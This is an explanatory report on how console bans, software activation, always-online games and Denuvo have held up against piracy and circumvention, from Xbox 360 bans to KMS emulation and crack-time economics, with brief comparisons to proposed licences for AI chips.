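Microsoft later showed that it could disable an Xbox 360 much more thoroughly. In 2012 it began selling consoles for a small first payment and a two-year contract. If the buyer stopped paying, a marker in the console's stored identity data kept it from playing anything. Tom's Hardware's *Console repairer encounters Xbox 360 that Microsoft banned over 'bad debt'* (2025) reports that a shop owner found such a console years later, and that a specialist explained that a 2019 update made consoles ignore the marker. One reader recalled that his console locked when his card payment failed and worked again within about 15 minutes after he updated the card. The bans for modification never went this far, so pirated games still ran on those consoles.

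Many banned consoles quickly appeared for sale. GameSpot's *Xbox Live purged of up to 1 million users* mentions 74 on Craigslist's San Francisco Bay Area pages alone. Eddy (2009), in *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist*, found hundreds of modified consoles for sale in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, mostly for $150 to $200 with games and accessories. On eBay, bids started as low as $10 and immediate-purchase prices at around $70. Some sellers recommended the consoles for young children or for adults who didn't want to play online.

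These listings are good evidence that some owners cared more about Xbox Live than about free games, but not of how many did. Even 5,000 listings would have been less than 1% of 600,000 consoles, and reporters counted them only in the first few days, before most owners had decided what to do. Other people were advertising to buy banned consoles at a steep discount. The ban made a pirate console cheaper for buyers who only played alone, so resale moved some of these machines to people the ban didn't affect.

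### How Microsoft could detect a modified drive

Microsoft kept its detection methods secret. Stephen Toulouse, who ran policy and enforcement for Xbox Live, explained that whole internet forums were studying every word the company published about them to find a way around them (Engadget, *Microsoft reversing recent Xbox Live bans caused by software error*, 2011).

The general method is still fairly clear. A home-made copy of a disc can't reproduce every physical feature of a factory-pressed original, so the modified drive has to return false results when the console tests for those features. On most of these consoles, the owner had changed only the drive. The main processor still ran only software that Microsoft had signed, and Microsoft could send that software new tests over the network. icode4.coffee explains that Xbox Live could deliver small signed anti-cheat programs, which ran with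 the hypervisor's privileges. Under the terms of service, users agreed that Microsoft could send programs to the console to look for modifications and, as E-Commerce Times notes, could retrieve information from the console and anything connected to it.

GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* gives the most detailed account of one such scheme, which Microsoft introduced in late 2010. A new start-up test was meant to stop pirated games from loading. For the most popular online games, such as Call of Duty: Black Ops, consoles also downloaded new disc tests every so often, and a wrong answer typically marked the console for a ban. Both parts failed because new drive firmware got past the start-up test and pirates built the right answers to the disc tests into later copies of the games. The right answer to each test was the same for every copy of a game, which allowed the kind of replay that a nonce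 prevents.

Some owners tried to avoid detection by unplugging the network cable before starting a pirated game. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* reports that in 2008 people who had done this said they were still blocked. A reader of the hobbyist site Hackaday (2009) claimed that the console measured tiny delays in the drive's replies, stored the results, and uploaded them the next time it connected. Microsoft never confirmed either account. If they are right, an owner who played a pirated game offline could avoid a ban only by never reconnecting.

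A company can receive clear evidence of copying for years without banning anyone, as Microsoft seems to have done with Xbox 360 hard drives. Microsoft charged $99 for a 20-gigabyte drive at launch, when an 80-gigabyte PC drive cost $57, so some owners made cheaper drives imitate official ones. Each official drive carries a signed block of data with its own serial number. Nobody can forge the signature, so people downloaded one genuine block and changed their drives to match it. Eaton (2023), in *How the Xbox 360 knows if your hard-drive is genuine*, found that consoles regularly send this block to Microsoft as part of a security challenge. A few consoles might honestly share a drive, but Microsoft could see thousands reporting the same serial number. Eaton found no evidence that it ever banned anyone for this. Perhaps it didn't think a few lost hard-drive sales were worth angering paying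 subscribers.

### What owners tried next

The developer of the best-known drive firmware, who used the name c4eva, responded to the 2009 bans with a version meant to look as much like Microsoft's original as possible. The software was free, but the owner had to open the console to install it, and Digital Trends reports that shops charged about $100 to modify one. The new version could help a console that Microsoft hadn't yet caught, though c4eva couldn't know what the next test would look for. The firmware couldn't lift an existing ban, because the list of banned consoles was on Microsoft's server.

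Staying offline was free and safe, but it meant giving up most online play. Many Xbox games let consoles in the same room play each other without using Microsoft's servers. One Hackaday reader, banned twice in about two weeks, described using a free program that carried this local traffic over the internet, so that he could play Modern Warfare 2 with strangers again. Another reader warned that cheating was common on such services. They were worse than Xbox Live and had fewer players, but they let banned players keep some online play.

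Microsoft advised banned owners to buy another console, which Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009) reports was the only way back online. An owner could then keep the modified console for pirated games and use the new one on Xbox Live, paying the full price of a console but losing little else. Some people modified the replacement too. The reader who found the substitute service said that Microsoft banned his second console within 24 hours. He returned it to the shop for a refund, bought a third, modified that as well and kept it offline. We can't tell from these anonymous stories how common such behaviour was.

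The most ambitious response was to give a banned console another console's identity. Every Xbox 360 stores unique certificates and secret keys, which together serve as its device key. If an owner replaced them with those from an unbanned console, Microsoft's server would identify the banned console as the unbanned one.

Few people could use this method. The console encrypts its identity data with another key, unique to its processor, and an owner could read that key only by running unapproved programs on the console. Microsoft had closed the usual way of doing so with an update in the summer of 2009. Nearly everyone banned that November had been online recently and so had the update, and fuses in the processor prevented them from going back to older software. A reader of Tom's Guide's *Fix Arrives for Banned Xbox 360 Consoles* quoted an explanation of this from the hobbyist site Xbox-Scene.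 Only owners who had saved their processor key before updating could use the method.

Owners of banned consoles also needed a second, unbanned console to copy an identity from, and they could have used that one online instead. Copying the identity let them take the modified console online, but not while the clean one was using Xbox Live. Microsoft's ban applied to the identity, so if Microsoft caught the modified console again, both consoles lost access. Users quoted by Digital Trends suspected that connecting both at once might be enough to trigger a ban.

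A valid identity therefore cost about as much as a working console. One Hackaday reader wondered whether data from a broken console would also work, which would have made identities much cheaper, but admitted that the idea was only theoretical.

The server checks occasionally failed. SiliconANGLE's *Banned XBox’ers Allowed Back onto XBox Live* (2011) reports that in April 2011 some banned consoles could connect again after their owners installed a certain system update. Microsoft soon fixed the problem.

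### Nintendo's certificates

Nintendo relied on its servers even more heavily. In April 2018 hackers revealed a hardware flaw in its Switch console that no update could repair. The group Team-Xecuter promised a product that would work on any Switch, whatever software it had. Nintendo could still decide which consoles its network would serve, and a hacker known as SciresM examined how it did so.

TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* summarises the findings. The factory gives each Switch its own certificate, with a secret key, and stores it in a protected part of the processor. Nintendo's previous handheld, the 3DS, had nothing like this, so the company couldn't be sure which console was making a request. When a player takes a game online, the Switch goes through these steps:

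1. The console uses its certificate to ask Nintendo's server for a token, a temporary pass that allows it to go online. The server refuses if Nintendo has banned that certificate.
2. The server authorises the player's Nintendo account.
3. The console asks for a second token for the particular game and sends evidence that the player has a legitimate copy.

For a game on a cartridge, the evidence is a certificate unique to that cartridge. For a downloaded game, it is a ticket, signed by Nintendo, that identifies the console and the account that bought the game. The server can compare the console named in the ticket with the one that is connecting. GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch* quotes SciresM's conclusion that nobody can forge these tickets and that a mismatch leads to a ban.

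Nintendo's design is stronger than Microsoft's disc tests. Microsoft had to infer from a drive's behaviour whether a disc was genuine, and a good enough imitation could pass. Nintendo requires a ticket or certificate that only it can issue. Even someone with complete control of a Switch can't produce a ticket for a game that nobody bought on it. They could copy a genuine certificate from another game card, but Nintendo would see the duplicate on its server.

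The design protects only online use. Lifehacker Australia points out that these checks happen when the console connects, so Nintendo probably can't detect a pirated game on a Switch that never goes online. It adds that the console might record offline play and report it later, as some people believed the Xbox 360 did.

Nintendo went further in its user agreement in May 2025, before it released the Switch 2. *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* (Morris, 2025) reports that under the new terms, Nintendo may make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if the user tampers with its protections. Nintendo didn't explain how it would do this. The console would have to carry out an instruction to disable itself, so a modified console that stayed offline would never receive it, and one that connected might ignore it.

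In practice the first bans were milder. In June 2025 Nintendo began blocking Switch 2 consoles whose owners had used the MIG Flash, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games. Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 owner after they played used Switch 1 games* says that these bans cut the consoles off from Nintendo's online services but didn't "brick" them, or make them unusable. Some of the affected owners said they had copied only games they owned.

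Losing those services hurts owners more than it did in 2009. One banned Switch 2 owner couldn't download games he had already paid for. A ban takes away more when more of an owner's games exist only as downloads, even if Nintendo doesn't improve the lock on the console.

### What the bans achieved

Microsoft's bans kept many modified consoles, probably hundreds of thousands, off Xbox Live. Copying another console's identity was too difficult and expensive to bring many of them back, and no cheap, general way to reverse a ban appeared in 2009. If the purpose was to protect honest players from cheats, the bans succeeded, although a banned player could return with a new console.

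The bans did not restore the console's lock against pirated games. People with banned consoles kept playing them offline, and people whose consoles Microsoft hadn't caught kept playing them online. In the summer of 2011 Microsoft tried to repair the local check instead, with an update that overwrote modified drive firmware and a new disc format that was harder to copy. Owners of modified consoles had to open them and modify the drives again. By that autumn hackers claimed to have beaten the new format as well. GamesIndustry.biz suggested in the second part of its account that Microsoft might have to give up on securing discs and concentrate on protecting Xbox Live.

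Sony did better with new encryption keys. After hackers broke the PlayStation 3's signatures, Sony used new keys for later games and hid them where hackers could no longer easily read them. In autumn 2011, anyone who wanted to keep a pirate console had to stay on old firmware, which could neither connect to Sony's network nor run games that needed the newer version. These owners therefore lost access to new games even offline, whereas Microsoft's bans had never blocked new games offline. GamesIndustry.biz judged that the PlayStation 3 had gone from the most compromised console on the market to the most secure, though it made that judgment less than a year after the break.

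Nobody knows how many people the bans deterred. Microsoft didn't publish the number of consoles it banned or an estimate of how many owners had modified theirs, so we can't calculate the chance of being caught. It was still finding modified consoles to ban in 2011, more than four years after the first bans, so many owners had either decided to take the risk or hadn't believed in it. Others presumably saw what had happened to people like Raz and decided not to modify their consoles.

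### Bans on people who had done nothing wrong

The main objection to these bans is that they sometimes hit honest customers, who then found it hard to prove their innocence. In May 2007, several people said Microsoft had banned their unmodified consoles, according to techpartner.news' *Microsoft bans modded Xbox 360s from Live*, but nobody could check their claims. In the clearest case, faulty detection software led Microsoft to ban unmodified consoles between 29 August and 9 September 2011.

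Microsoft's support staff told some of the owners to buy new consoles. According to GamesIndustry.biz, the company accepted that it was wrong only after a concerted campaign, with help from the BBC consumer programme Watchdog. It then reversed the bans and gave each owner three months of Xbox Live and $20 in credit. In *A Guest Post from Stepto Regarding Console Suspensions*, Toulouse apologised and said Microsoft had stopped using the software. He said the bans had affected a "handful" of consoles and a very small percentage of users.

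On a large service, even a low error rate can get many honest owners banned. Suppose that 600,000 of 20 million consoles are modified, and that a test catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand honest consoles. The service would then ban 19,400 honest owners, about 3% of everyone banned but less than 0.1% of all customers. These figures are only an illustration, since Microsoft never published its error rate.

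Microsoft replied that it banned consoles conservatively, usually after its staff had reviewed a lot of data, and that it rarely relied on automatic detection. Toulouse also defended the secrecy, arguing that any detail about what the software looked for would help people evade it. This is a reasonable argument, but an honest owner who doesn't know what the evidence is can't easily show that it's wrong. The EFF complained more broadly about the terms of service, which gave Microsoft "complete and sole discretion" over the service and gave owners no right of appeal. After the 2011 mistake, Toulouse promised a more open process for disputing bans. Microsoft now has a procedure for requesting a review and says that it bans devices only in extreme circumstances.

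People who bought used consoles could inherit a ban that a previous owner had earned. Gizmodo's *Gamer Buys Banned Refurbished Xbox 360* relays an unconfirmed report from 2007 of a refurbished console, supposedly certified by Microsoft, that had a lifetime ban. Microsoft reportedly refused to lift the ban, though the shop gave a refund. In 2009 Hryb warned that anyone who bought a banned console would be unable to use Xbox Live, and Make's *Banned Xboxs flood online marketplaces* reports that eBay told buyers to be careful. Lifting bans for new owners would have helped these buyers, but any banned owner could then have claimed to have bought the console used.

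Nintendo's system creates the same problem with used games. Somebody can copy a game card, sell the original, and keep playing the copy. When both go online, Nintendo sees the same code twice and knows one is a copy, but the code alone doesn't show which. GameRevolution warned in 2018 that bans on individual game cards could affect people who bought them second-hand.

Nintendo seems to have banned a Switch 2 owner from its online services by mistake in July 2025, the day after he installed updates for four used games he had bought through Facebook Marketplace. He sent Nintendo the sales listing and photographs of the cards, and the company quickly lifted the ban. Engadget's *Switch 2 user warns about accidental ban after playing preowned game cards* quotes him calling the process "painless and fluid". The account is his own, and other users warned that Nintendo doesn't always reverse such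 bans. He also knew what he had to prove, and a buyer who had paid cash and kept no record would have had much less evidence.

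## Software activation and games that need a constant connection

Console bans took away online services but left owners with everything the machine could do on its own. Publishers of PC software wanted to stop a program from running at all unless a server had approved it. Their checks ranged from a single approval at installation to a connection that had to stay up the whole time someone was playing. Even a constant connection didn't hold for long when the server supplied little except permission.

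### Windows XP's single approval

Microsoft introduced activation to Windows with Windows XP, which went on sale in October 2001. The main target was casual copying, in which people install one purchased copy on several PCs. Microsoft cited an estimate that this made up as much as half of all software piracy.

Activating a boxed copy of Windows took a one-time server check. Windows combined a number derived from the product key with a short code calculated from ten facts about the PC, including its processor type, hard drive and network card. It sent both to Microsoft, whose server returned a signed certificate that nobody could forge. Windows stored the certificate and from then on checked only the PC. This check was meant to stop people from copying an activated hard disk onto another machine. If enough of the hardware had changed, Windows required a new approval. On a desktop PC, that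 took four changes if one was the network card and six otherwise.

The PC didn't need an internet connection, because its owner could read a 50-digit number to Microsoft by phone and type in a 42-digit reply.

Microsoft deliberately kept the hardware code vague to protect customers' privacy. For example, it used only six bits from the processor's serial number, enough for 64 different values, at a time when manufacturers were selling more than 100 million PCs a year. Two PCs could therefore produce the same code, whereas each Nintendo Switch has its own certificate.

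Many PCs never went through this process. Microsoft expected more than 80% of new PCs to arrive already activated, in some cases through a local check for the manufacturer's marker in the PC's firmware. Companies with volume licences, which cover many PCs at once, didn't have to activate either, and pirates used that exemption to get around activation before XP went on sale.

Windows XP could be used without permission five weeks before its release, when a piracy group leaked a genuine volume key and pirates also got hold of the special installation disc that accepted it. Tom's Hardware's *Legendary Microsoft developer reveals the true story* (2025) gives the account of Dave Plummer, who worked on the first version of activation and calls this "a disastrous leak". XP didn't require activation for this key, so a copy installed with it never contacted Microsoft. Microsoft blocked the key in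 later updates.

The activation algorithm itself lasted far longer. *Hackers Fully Crack Windows XP Activation* reports that hackers took more than 20 years to reproduce it completely and activate any XP machine offline. By then, people had found various workarounds and Microsoft had retired XP's activation servers, so the crack had little practical use. Pirates did not need to break the algorithm while they had copies that didn't use it.

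### An approval server that customers run

Microsoft ended the exemption with Windows Vista, which it launched for businesses on 30 November 2006. Large organisations didn't want every PC to contact Microsoft separately, so the company offered them the Key Management Service (KMS), which lets a customer run an approval server on its own network.

According to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, a KMS activation is valid for 180 days, and each PC tries to renew it every seven days. A PC that loses contact with the server can therefore run for up to about six months before it needs to connect again.

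When a PC requests approval, the server adds it to a list and returns the number of machines that have sent requests recently. A Windows PC activates if that number is at least 25, while a computer running Windows Server needs only five. The first PC therefore receives the number 1 and has to keep sending requests until enough other machines have sent theirs. According to Petri's *Unlocking the Power of Microsoft KMS*, Microsoft set this minimum mainly to discourage individuals from running a server for a few PCs.

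Microsoft's *Understanding KMS* states that after the customer activates a KMS server once, online or by telephone, the server sends Microsoft no information. Microsoft can limit how many servers use one key, normally to six, but it doesn't learn how many PCs those servers approve or who owns them.

KMS is therefore hardly a server check, because the vendor doesn't control the server. Each PC relies on a count from a computer that the customer owns, and whoever controls that computer can make it report 25.

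Pirates took eight days to get around Vista's enterprise activation. *Pirates Spoof Vista's Enterprise Activation* (Keizer, 2006) reported on 8 December 2006 that they were distributing a KMS server as a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The server could activate a pirated copy of Vista and keep it activated. *Hackers release workaround for Vista's enterprise activation* (Forno, 2006), which passed on a report from the technology site Ars Technica, described more of the method's limits. It worked only on the Business and Enterprise editions, because the Home and Ultimate editions couldn't use KMS. Users still had to renew activation every 180 days, and their copies would fail a separate Microsoft test, Windows Genuine Advantage, unless they tampered with that too.

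Pirates could choose an edition of Vista that used KMS, so the protection on the other editions didn't matter much. James Bannan of APC Magazine, which broke the story, thought the pirates' need to get hold of a server showed that Vista's activation was "still holding strong". That was a reasonable view of the editions that couldn't use KMS.

Later tools simplified the process. KMSPico activates Microsoft products through an unofficial KMS server, according to *KMSPico explained* by the security firm ThreatDown, and several similar tools exist. Microsoft has acknowledged that KMS was vulnerable to what Petri's *Microsoft to Add TPM-Based Attestation to Secure Windows KMS Activation* calls "spoofed or cloned" servers. Signed replies would defeat an imitation server but not a clone, which has a copy of the secret key.

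Designers of licences for AI chips could face the same choice. A data centre operator that keeps its chips off the internet might well ask to run a licence server on its own premises, and it would then control the server meant to restrict its use of the chips.

### What Microsoft repaired in 2025

An emulated KMS server has to keep renewing a PC's approval, which lasts only 180 days each time. The hobbyist group Massgrave published a method called KMS38 that needed no server, real or emulated. Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025) explains that KMS38 tricked a Microsoft program that helps decide whether a PC is eligible for an upgrade. This gave the PC an approval valid until 19 January 2038, the last date that one common computer date format can store. The expiring licence had become almost a one-time activation.

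Microsoft ended KMS38 in stages. In January 2024 it removed the program from the installation files for a new version of Windows, so a major upgrade would cancel the long approval. An update in November 2025 disabled the method entirely, although Microsoft didn't mention this in its release notes.

The change probably didn't hurt KMS38 users much. Windows Central's *Microsoft takes out the trash* (2025) predicted that their PCs would go back to an unactivated state, in which the PC still runs but shows a watermark and offers fewer ways to personalise Windows.

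The update removed one local method but did not end unlicensed activation. Neowin reported that two of Massgrave's other methods still worked. One of them, TSforge, can allegedly bypass Microsoft's entire activation system, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is using TPM chips to crack down on pirated Windows activations* (2026). A PC still couldn't distinguish a company's activation server from a pirate's, and TechSpot thought that ordinary KMS emulation should still work, including a Massgrave service that contacts a fake server every six months.

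Microsoft announced a fix for that in July 2026. A KMS server will have to use its Trusted Platform Module to prove which machine it is and that nobody has tampered with it. A cloned server should fail, because copying its software doesn't copy the key inside the module. *Microsoft Strengthening Key Management Service* states that this proof becomes mandatory with the next long-term release of Windows Server. Notebookcheck pointed out that July that nothing had changed yet, though existing servers would soon start displaying notices about whether they were ready. The proof will matter only for PCs that require it, and it won't stop anyone from altering the approval stored on a PC.

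Microsoft still lets customers legitimately activate PCs that aren't connected to the internet. On 3 December 2025 it replaced its automated telephone service with a website, which customers can reach from a phone or another connected device. Microsoft says that it still supports offline activation, and a Microsoft manager quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft Kills Offline Phone-Based Windows Activation, Moves Fully Online Now* explains that the PC itself doesn't need the internet, although the headline suggests that offline activation has ended. Somebody has to carry the approval to the disconnected machine by hand, as with the AI-chip licences that Petrie would let operators bring in on a storage device.

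### Ubisoft's constant connection

In March 2010 the French games publisher Ubisoft introduced a much stricter system for its PC games. Players had to stay connected to Ubisoft's servers while they played, even in single-player games such as Assassin's Creed II. If the connection failed, the game stopped and players could lose their progress.

An early crack of Ubisoft's DRM let players start the game but not get beyond a certain point. Techdirt's *Ubisoft's Annoying New DRM Cracked Within Hours Of Release* (2010) reported the crack by 4 March. The next day, one of the site's readers pointed out that cracked copies stopped partway through the game, and that Ubisoft itself had said so. therufus later confirmed this in *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot.

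The group Skid Row released the full crack in late April. On 23 April the columnist Shamus Young wrote that the system had lasted "only six weeks or so", which fits the American release of Assassin's Creed II on 9 March. Techdirt's readers were already discussing the first crack on 4 March, and counting from then to Young's column gives at most 50 days, or just over seven weeks. Both reports were right in a sense, because people could start the game without permission within hours but could not finish it for more than a month.

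Skid Row claimed that its method was new. Yam reports in *Ubisoft's DRM for Assassin's Creed II is Cracked* that some earlier cracks had emulated the server, whereas Skid Row said it had removed the need for a connection. Game Informer, in *Ubisoft DRM Hacked*, and several other outlets accepted this.

A reader of therufus's post disagreed, arguing that Skid Row had taken the values the emulator used to supply and stored them in a file beside the game. If Skid Row had really removed the protection, he reasoned, it could have cracked Ubisoft's other games the same way, including those that had no emulator. This is one anonymous comment, but it would explain why the first crack stalled. If the game needed particular values from the server to continue, a player who bypassed the login would get only as far as the first missing value.

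Which account was right mattered a lot to Ubisoft, though it made no difference to someone who wanted to play Assassin's Creed II. A general way of removing the check would unlock every game that used the system, while a file of stored values unlocks only one, so pirates have to collect a new set for each release.

The system also let attackers stop everyone's game at once. Polo reports in *Ubisoft's Assassin's Creed 2 DRM Has Been Cracked* that a cyberattack in March took down Ubisoft's authentication servers for several hours, so paying customers couldn't play two of its most popular games. A pirated copy with its own emulator would have kept working, at least up to the point where it stalled. Ubisoft offered free games to players affected by the system's problems.

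One of Techdirt's readers summarised an argument by the game developer Jeff Vogel that publishers only want to hold off piracy for a limited time, while early sales are strongest. Publishers later paid for Denuvo's protection to get much the same kind of delay. A reader of Young's column claimed that pirates had the Xbox 360 version of Assassin's Creed II on the day it came out. If so, Ubisoft's servers held off piracy of the game about six weeks longer than the console's local check did.

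Another of Young's readers countered that Galactic Civilizations II, a strategy game sold without such protection, took just as long to become easy to find on file-sharing sites. Neither reader gave any evidence, and the two games had very different audiences. But any delay may depend partly on how much people want a pirated copy, and Ubisoft's boast that its system was hard to beat probably made some crackers more eager.

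### SimCity's disconnection timer

Electronic Arts (EA) released SimCity, a city-building game from its Maxis studio, in March 2013. Players had to log in to EA's servers even to build a city alone, and the game kicked them out after about 20 minutes without a connection. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of Maxis, defended the requirement on technical grounds. GameSpot's *Modders find way to play SimCity offline* (2013) quotes her telling another site that the game moved "a significant amount of the calculations to our servers".

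About a week after SimCity's release, a British modder who used the name UKAzzer showed that his city kept running while the game was disconnected. He switched on a debugging mode that the developers had left in the game and, as Tom's Hardware's *Play SimCity Offline?* describes, set the disconnection timer to unlimited. This suggests that the servers weren't doing a significant part of the simulation, because the game should otherwise have stopped working properly.

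Azzer's modification removed a local timer but couldn't change anything on EA's servers. Players still had to log in to start the game and to save their progress, because saved cities were stored on those servers. They also lost the regional features, through which neighbouring cities trade resources and send each other help.

He also found a weakness in EA's server. With the debugging mode on, he could edit highways outside his city's boundary, which the normal game didn't allow. When he reconnected, the server saved the result, although it could have rejected it.

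Azzer then examined the data passing between the game and EA. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *SimCity Modder Tells Us Offline Regional Play Easily Done*, he said that the server sent each player only a few raw numbers about neighbouring cities, such as how much spare power or how many fire engines they had. The player's own computer did the rest. He thought that, apart from storing cities and passing these numbers between players, the servers mostly ran invitations, chat and leaderboards and checked for cheating.

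Azzer couldn't see what the server calculated before it sent those numbers, and a server can do a lot of work and send back a very short answer, so the traffic alone doesn't prove him right. But he also described what happened to a city whose owner stopped playing. Suppose that city supplies water to a neighbour, and its owner stays away for a week. If the server were simulating the region, the deliveries should have reduced the city's reserves. Azzer said the owner would come back to exactly the same amount of water, because nothing had been simulating the city.

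An anonymous Maxis employee also told Rock Paper Shotgun that a limited single-player game wouldn't take much engineering. The site's writers, who said they weren't experts, asked Maxis to respond to Azzer's points and got no answer. On this evidence, Bradshaw greatly overstated what the servers did for someone playing alone.

However, Azzer seems to have underestimated the work needed to do without them. He guessed that the code for saving a city locally would take about an hour, plus a little more for the menus. Maxis released an official offline mode in March 2014, a year after the launch, and its engineers said the conversion had taken more than six months. The company had an obvious reason to make the job sound difficult, but unlike Azzer, it also had to produce something reliable enough for every customer.

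### A world on the server

Blizzard's World of Warcraft, released in November 2004, kept much more of the game on its servers. Thousands of people play in the same world, so the servers have to track where they are and what they have done. As one Slashdot reader explained in a discussion of Ubisoft's system, the player's computer holds the scenery and other artwork, while the server controls the monsters and handles communication between players.

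Removing the login would therefore only let a player into an empty landscape. Playing without Blizzard requires a private server that replaces the missing part. People can build one through server emulation, without breaking into Blizzard's machines.

Hobbyists did build such servers, but how long it took is unclear. The Slashdot readers were mentioning them as familiar by April 2010, so it took at most about 65 months from the game's release, and hobbyists may have had usable ones years earlier. The discussion also doesn't show how complete those servers were. A private server can let people walk around and talk long before its monsters fight correctly or its quests can be finished, so people would date the first usable one differently.

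Nostalrius, a later private server, recreated World of Warcraft as it was before its first expansion and attracted about 150,000 active players, by its operators' count. The operators closed it in April 2016 after a legal threat from Blizzard. The server gave players a version of the game that Blizzard no longer offered, but it gave them no access to Blizzard's own world or to any characters they had built up there.

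A private server has to keep running, unlike a cracked copy of Assassin's Creed II, and the publisher's lawyers can easily find a large one. One Slashdot reader complained that publishers were using US copyright law to shut down such servers even though nobody had hacked anything to build them.

### Did holding more on the server help?

The cases roughly follow the expected order, from protections that needed nothing from the vendor to a game whose world ran on its servers.

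| Product | What the vendor's server supplied | What people could do without it | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, volume copies | Nothing | Use Windows fully | Five weeks before release |
| Windows Vista, business editions | One approval of the customer's own server | Use Windows, with renewals every 180 days | 8 days |
| SimCity, disconnection timer | Permission to continue | Keep playing between logins | About a week |
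| Assassin's Creed II | Permission and, apparently, values the game needed | Finish the game | 6 to 7 weeks |
| SimCity, saving and regions | Saved cities and neighbours' figures | Both, through Maxis's own offline mode | About a year |
| World of Warcraft | A shared, running world | Play in a substitute world | At most 65 months |

The top half of the table is more reliable than the bottom. Where the vendor's server supplied only permission, or nothing, people ran the software without it almost immediately. SimCity's continuous permission checks held no longer than Microsoft's check every 180 days. The protection on Assassin's Creed II lasted several times longer, most likely because the game needed something that wasn't on its discs.

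Beyond that, the ranking is uncertain. Maxis itself ended SimCity's connection requirement after a year, so that year doesn't measure how long modders needed, and the figure for World of Warcraft is only an upper limit. If a good private server was running within a few months, the gap between World of Warcraft and Assassin's Creed II would mostly disappear. The products also appealed to different people, and a pirate who only wanted to avoid paying for Windows had no reason to spend years on one method when an easier one was available.

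The amount of data on the server may also matter less than whether the player's computer could replace what the server provides. SimCity's servers stored every player's cities, which must have been far more data than Ubisoft's game ever requested from its server. But a player's own computer could have saved those cities just as well, and Maxis eventually allowed it. World of Warcraft's server connected players to each other, and copying data from the disc or the network could not reproduce the other players.

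## Denuvo: crack times and the move to 14-day renewals

Most single-player games have no shared world like World of Warcraft's to keep on a server, so publishers that want to prevent copying have to rely mainly on checks inside the game. Since 2014, many have paid for Denuvo, a protection system for PC games made by an Austrian company of the same name, which is owned by the security firm Irdeto. For most of its history, Denuvo combined a single server check with many local ones. In 2026, a few games switched to an approval that expires after 14 days, much like the licences proposed for AI chips.

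### How Denuvo works

When a player first starts a protected game, the game contacts Denuvo's server, which approves that copy for that PC. This activation lasts until the PC's hardware or software changes. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* mentions a limit on the number of activations, which keeps one buyer from activating the game for dozens of friends.

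After that, the game keeps checking the PC's hardware while it runs. If someone copies an activated game to another PC, that PC's hardware doesn't match the approval.

A cracker who could find all these checks could remove them, so Denuvo disguises them. It runs parts of the game in a virtual machine, which here means a simulated processor that doesn't exist as hardware. The instructions for this processor are in an unfamiliar code, so a cracker has to work out what they do before deciding which belong to the game and which to the protection. Around 2018 Denuvo added another layer of disguise called VMProtect. Denuvo has always been an ordinary program, with no driver and no special privileges over the rest of the PC.

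How long this lasted depended heavily on the year. Tom's Hardware gives rough figures, which count from a game's release:

| Period | Time to a crack |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 to 2017 | Hardly any cracks for about a year and a half |
| Later in 2017 | Often release day |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Shorter again, after a full crack |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games uncracked, the rest broken well after release |
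| Early 2026 | Release day for some big games, using a bypass |

Denuvo recovered several times because each new game could carry a new version of the protection, an option DVDs did not have. The long lull in cracks after 2020 also had a simpler cause, since apparently only two people were cracking Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38. Against ten people with the same skills, the same software might have had a much worse record.

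### What a few weeks are worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much money Denuvo saves publishers. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Denuvo usually remained uncracked for the first 12 weeks, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

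Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated changes in sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of players. He found that after a crack appeared, a game earned about 19% less each week than it would have without one.

The total loss therefore depends on how much of the game's revenue is still to come:

total loss ≈ 19% × share of revenue still to come.

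A game cracked in its release week still has nearly all its revenue to come, and the loss is about 20%. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives Volckmann's estimates of the loss as 5% for a crack after six weeks and close to zero for one after 12 weeks. A 5% loss implies that only about 26% of the revenue (5 ÷ 19) was still to come after six weeks.

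Suppose a game would earn $100 million if nobody cracked it. A crack in the first week costs the publisher about $20 million and a crack in the sixth week about $5 million, so delaying the crack from the first week to the sixth saves about $15 million. Delaying it another six weeks saves at most $5 million more. If the same pattern held in 2010, Ubisoft's constant-connection system, which lasted six or seven weeks, avoided roughly three quarters of the possible loss.

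Press accounts differ on what the overall 15% figure measures. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue on average across the 86 games. heise online's *Games* reports 15% as the average loss in the first 12 weeks for cracked games, with a median of 20%.

These estimates assume that the timing of a crack is close to random. If it is, games cracked early and late should otherwise have sold similarly, and any difference after a crack is due to piracy. Volckmann looked for characteristics that would predict an early crack, including price, genre, popularity and user ratings, and found none.

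That supports the assumption without proving it, because a moderate pattern would be hard to detect in 86 games. For example, crackers may have hurried to break games that had a lot of early publicity and whose sales would have fallen quickly anyway. Volckmann's method would then attribute part of the normal fall to piracy. Cracks also came quickly in 2017 and slowly after 2020, so comparing fast and slow cracks partly means comparing different years, including the pandemic, when many people bought more games.

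The estimates also assume that reviews and player counts keep the same relationship to sales after a crack. These measures are a reasonable guide to how many people are buying, but a poor one to what each person paid. Since every game in the study had Denuvo, the results can't show how many customers Denuvo drove away. heise online quotes Volckmann as allowing for "potential gains from consumers who strongly dislike DRM" if publishers remove digital rights management (DRM), the general name for protections like Denuvo.

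Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. TechSpot says Ubisoft, EA, Square Enix and others already remove it some months after launch, while KitGuru thinks most publishers that remove it take about a year.

### Answering the checks from underneath

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published and documented a new method for bypassing Denuvo, and demonstrated it on the game Persona 5 Royal. The method left Denuvo's checks in place and supplied the responses needed to pass them, instead of finding and removing them.

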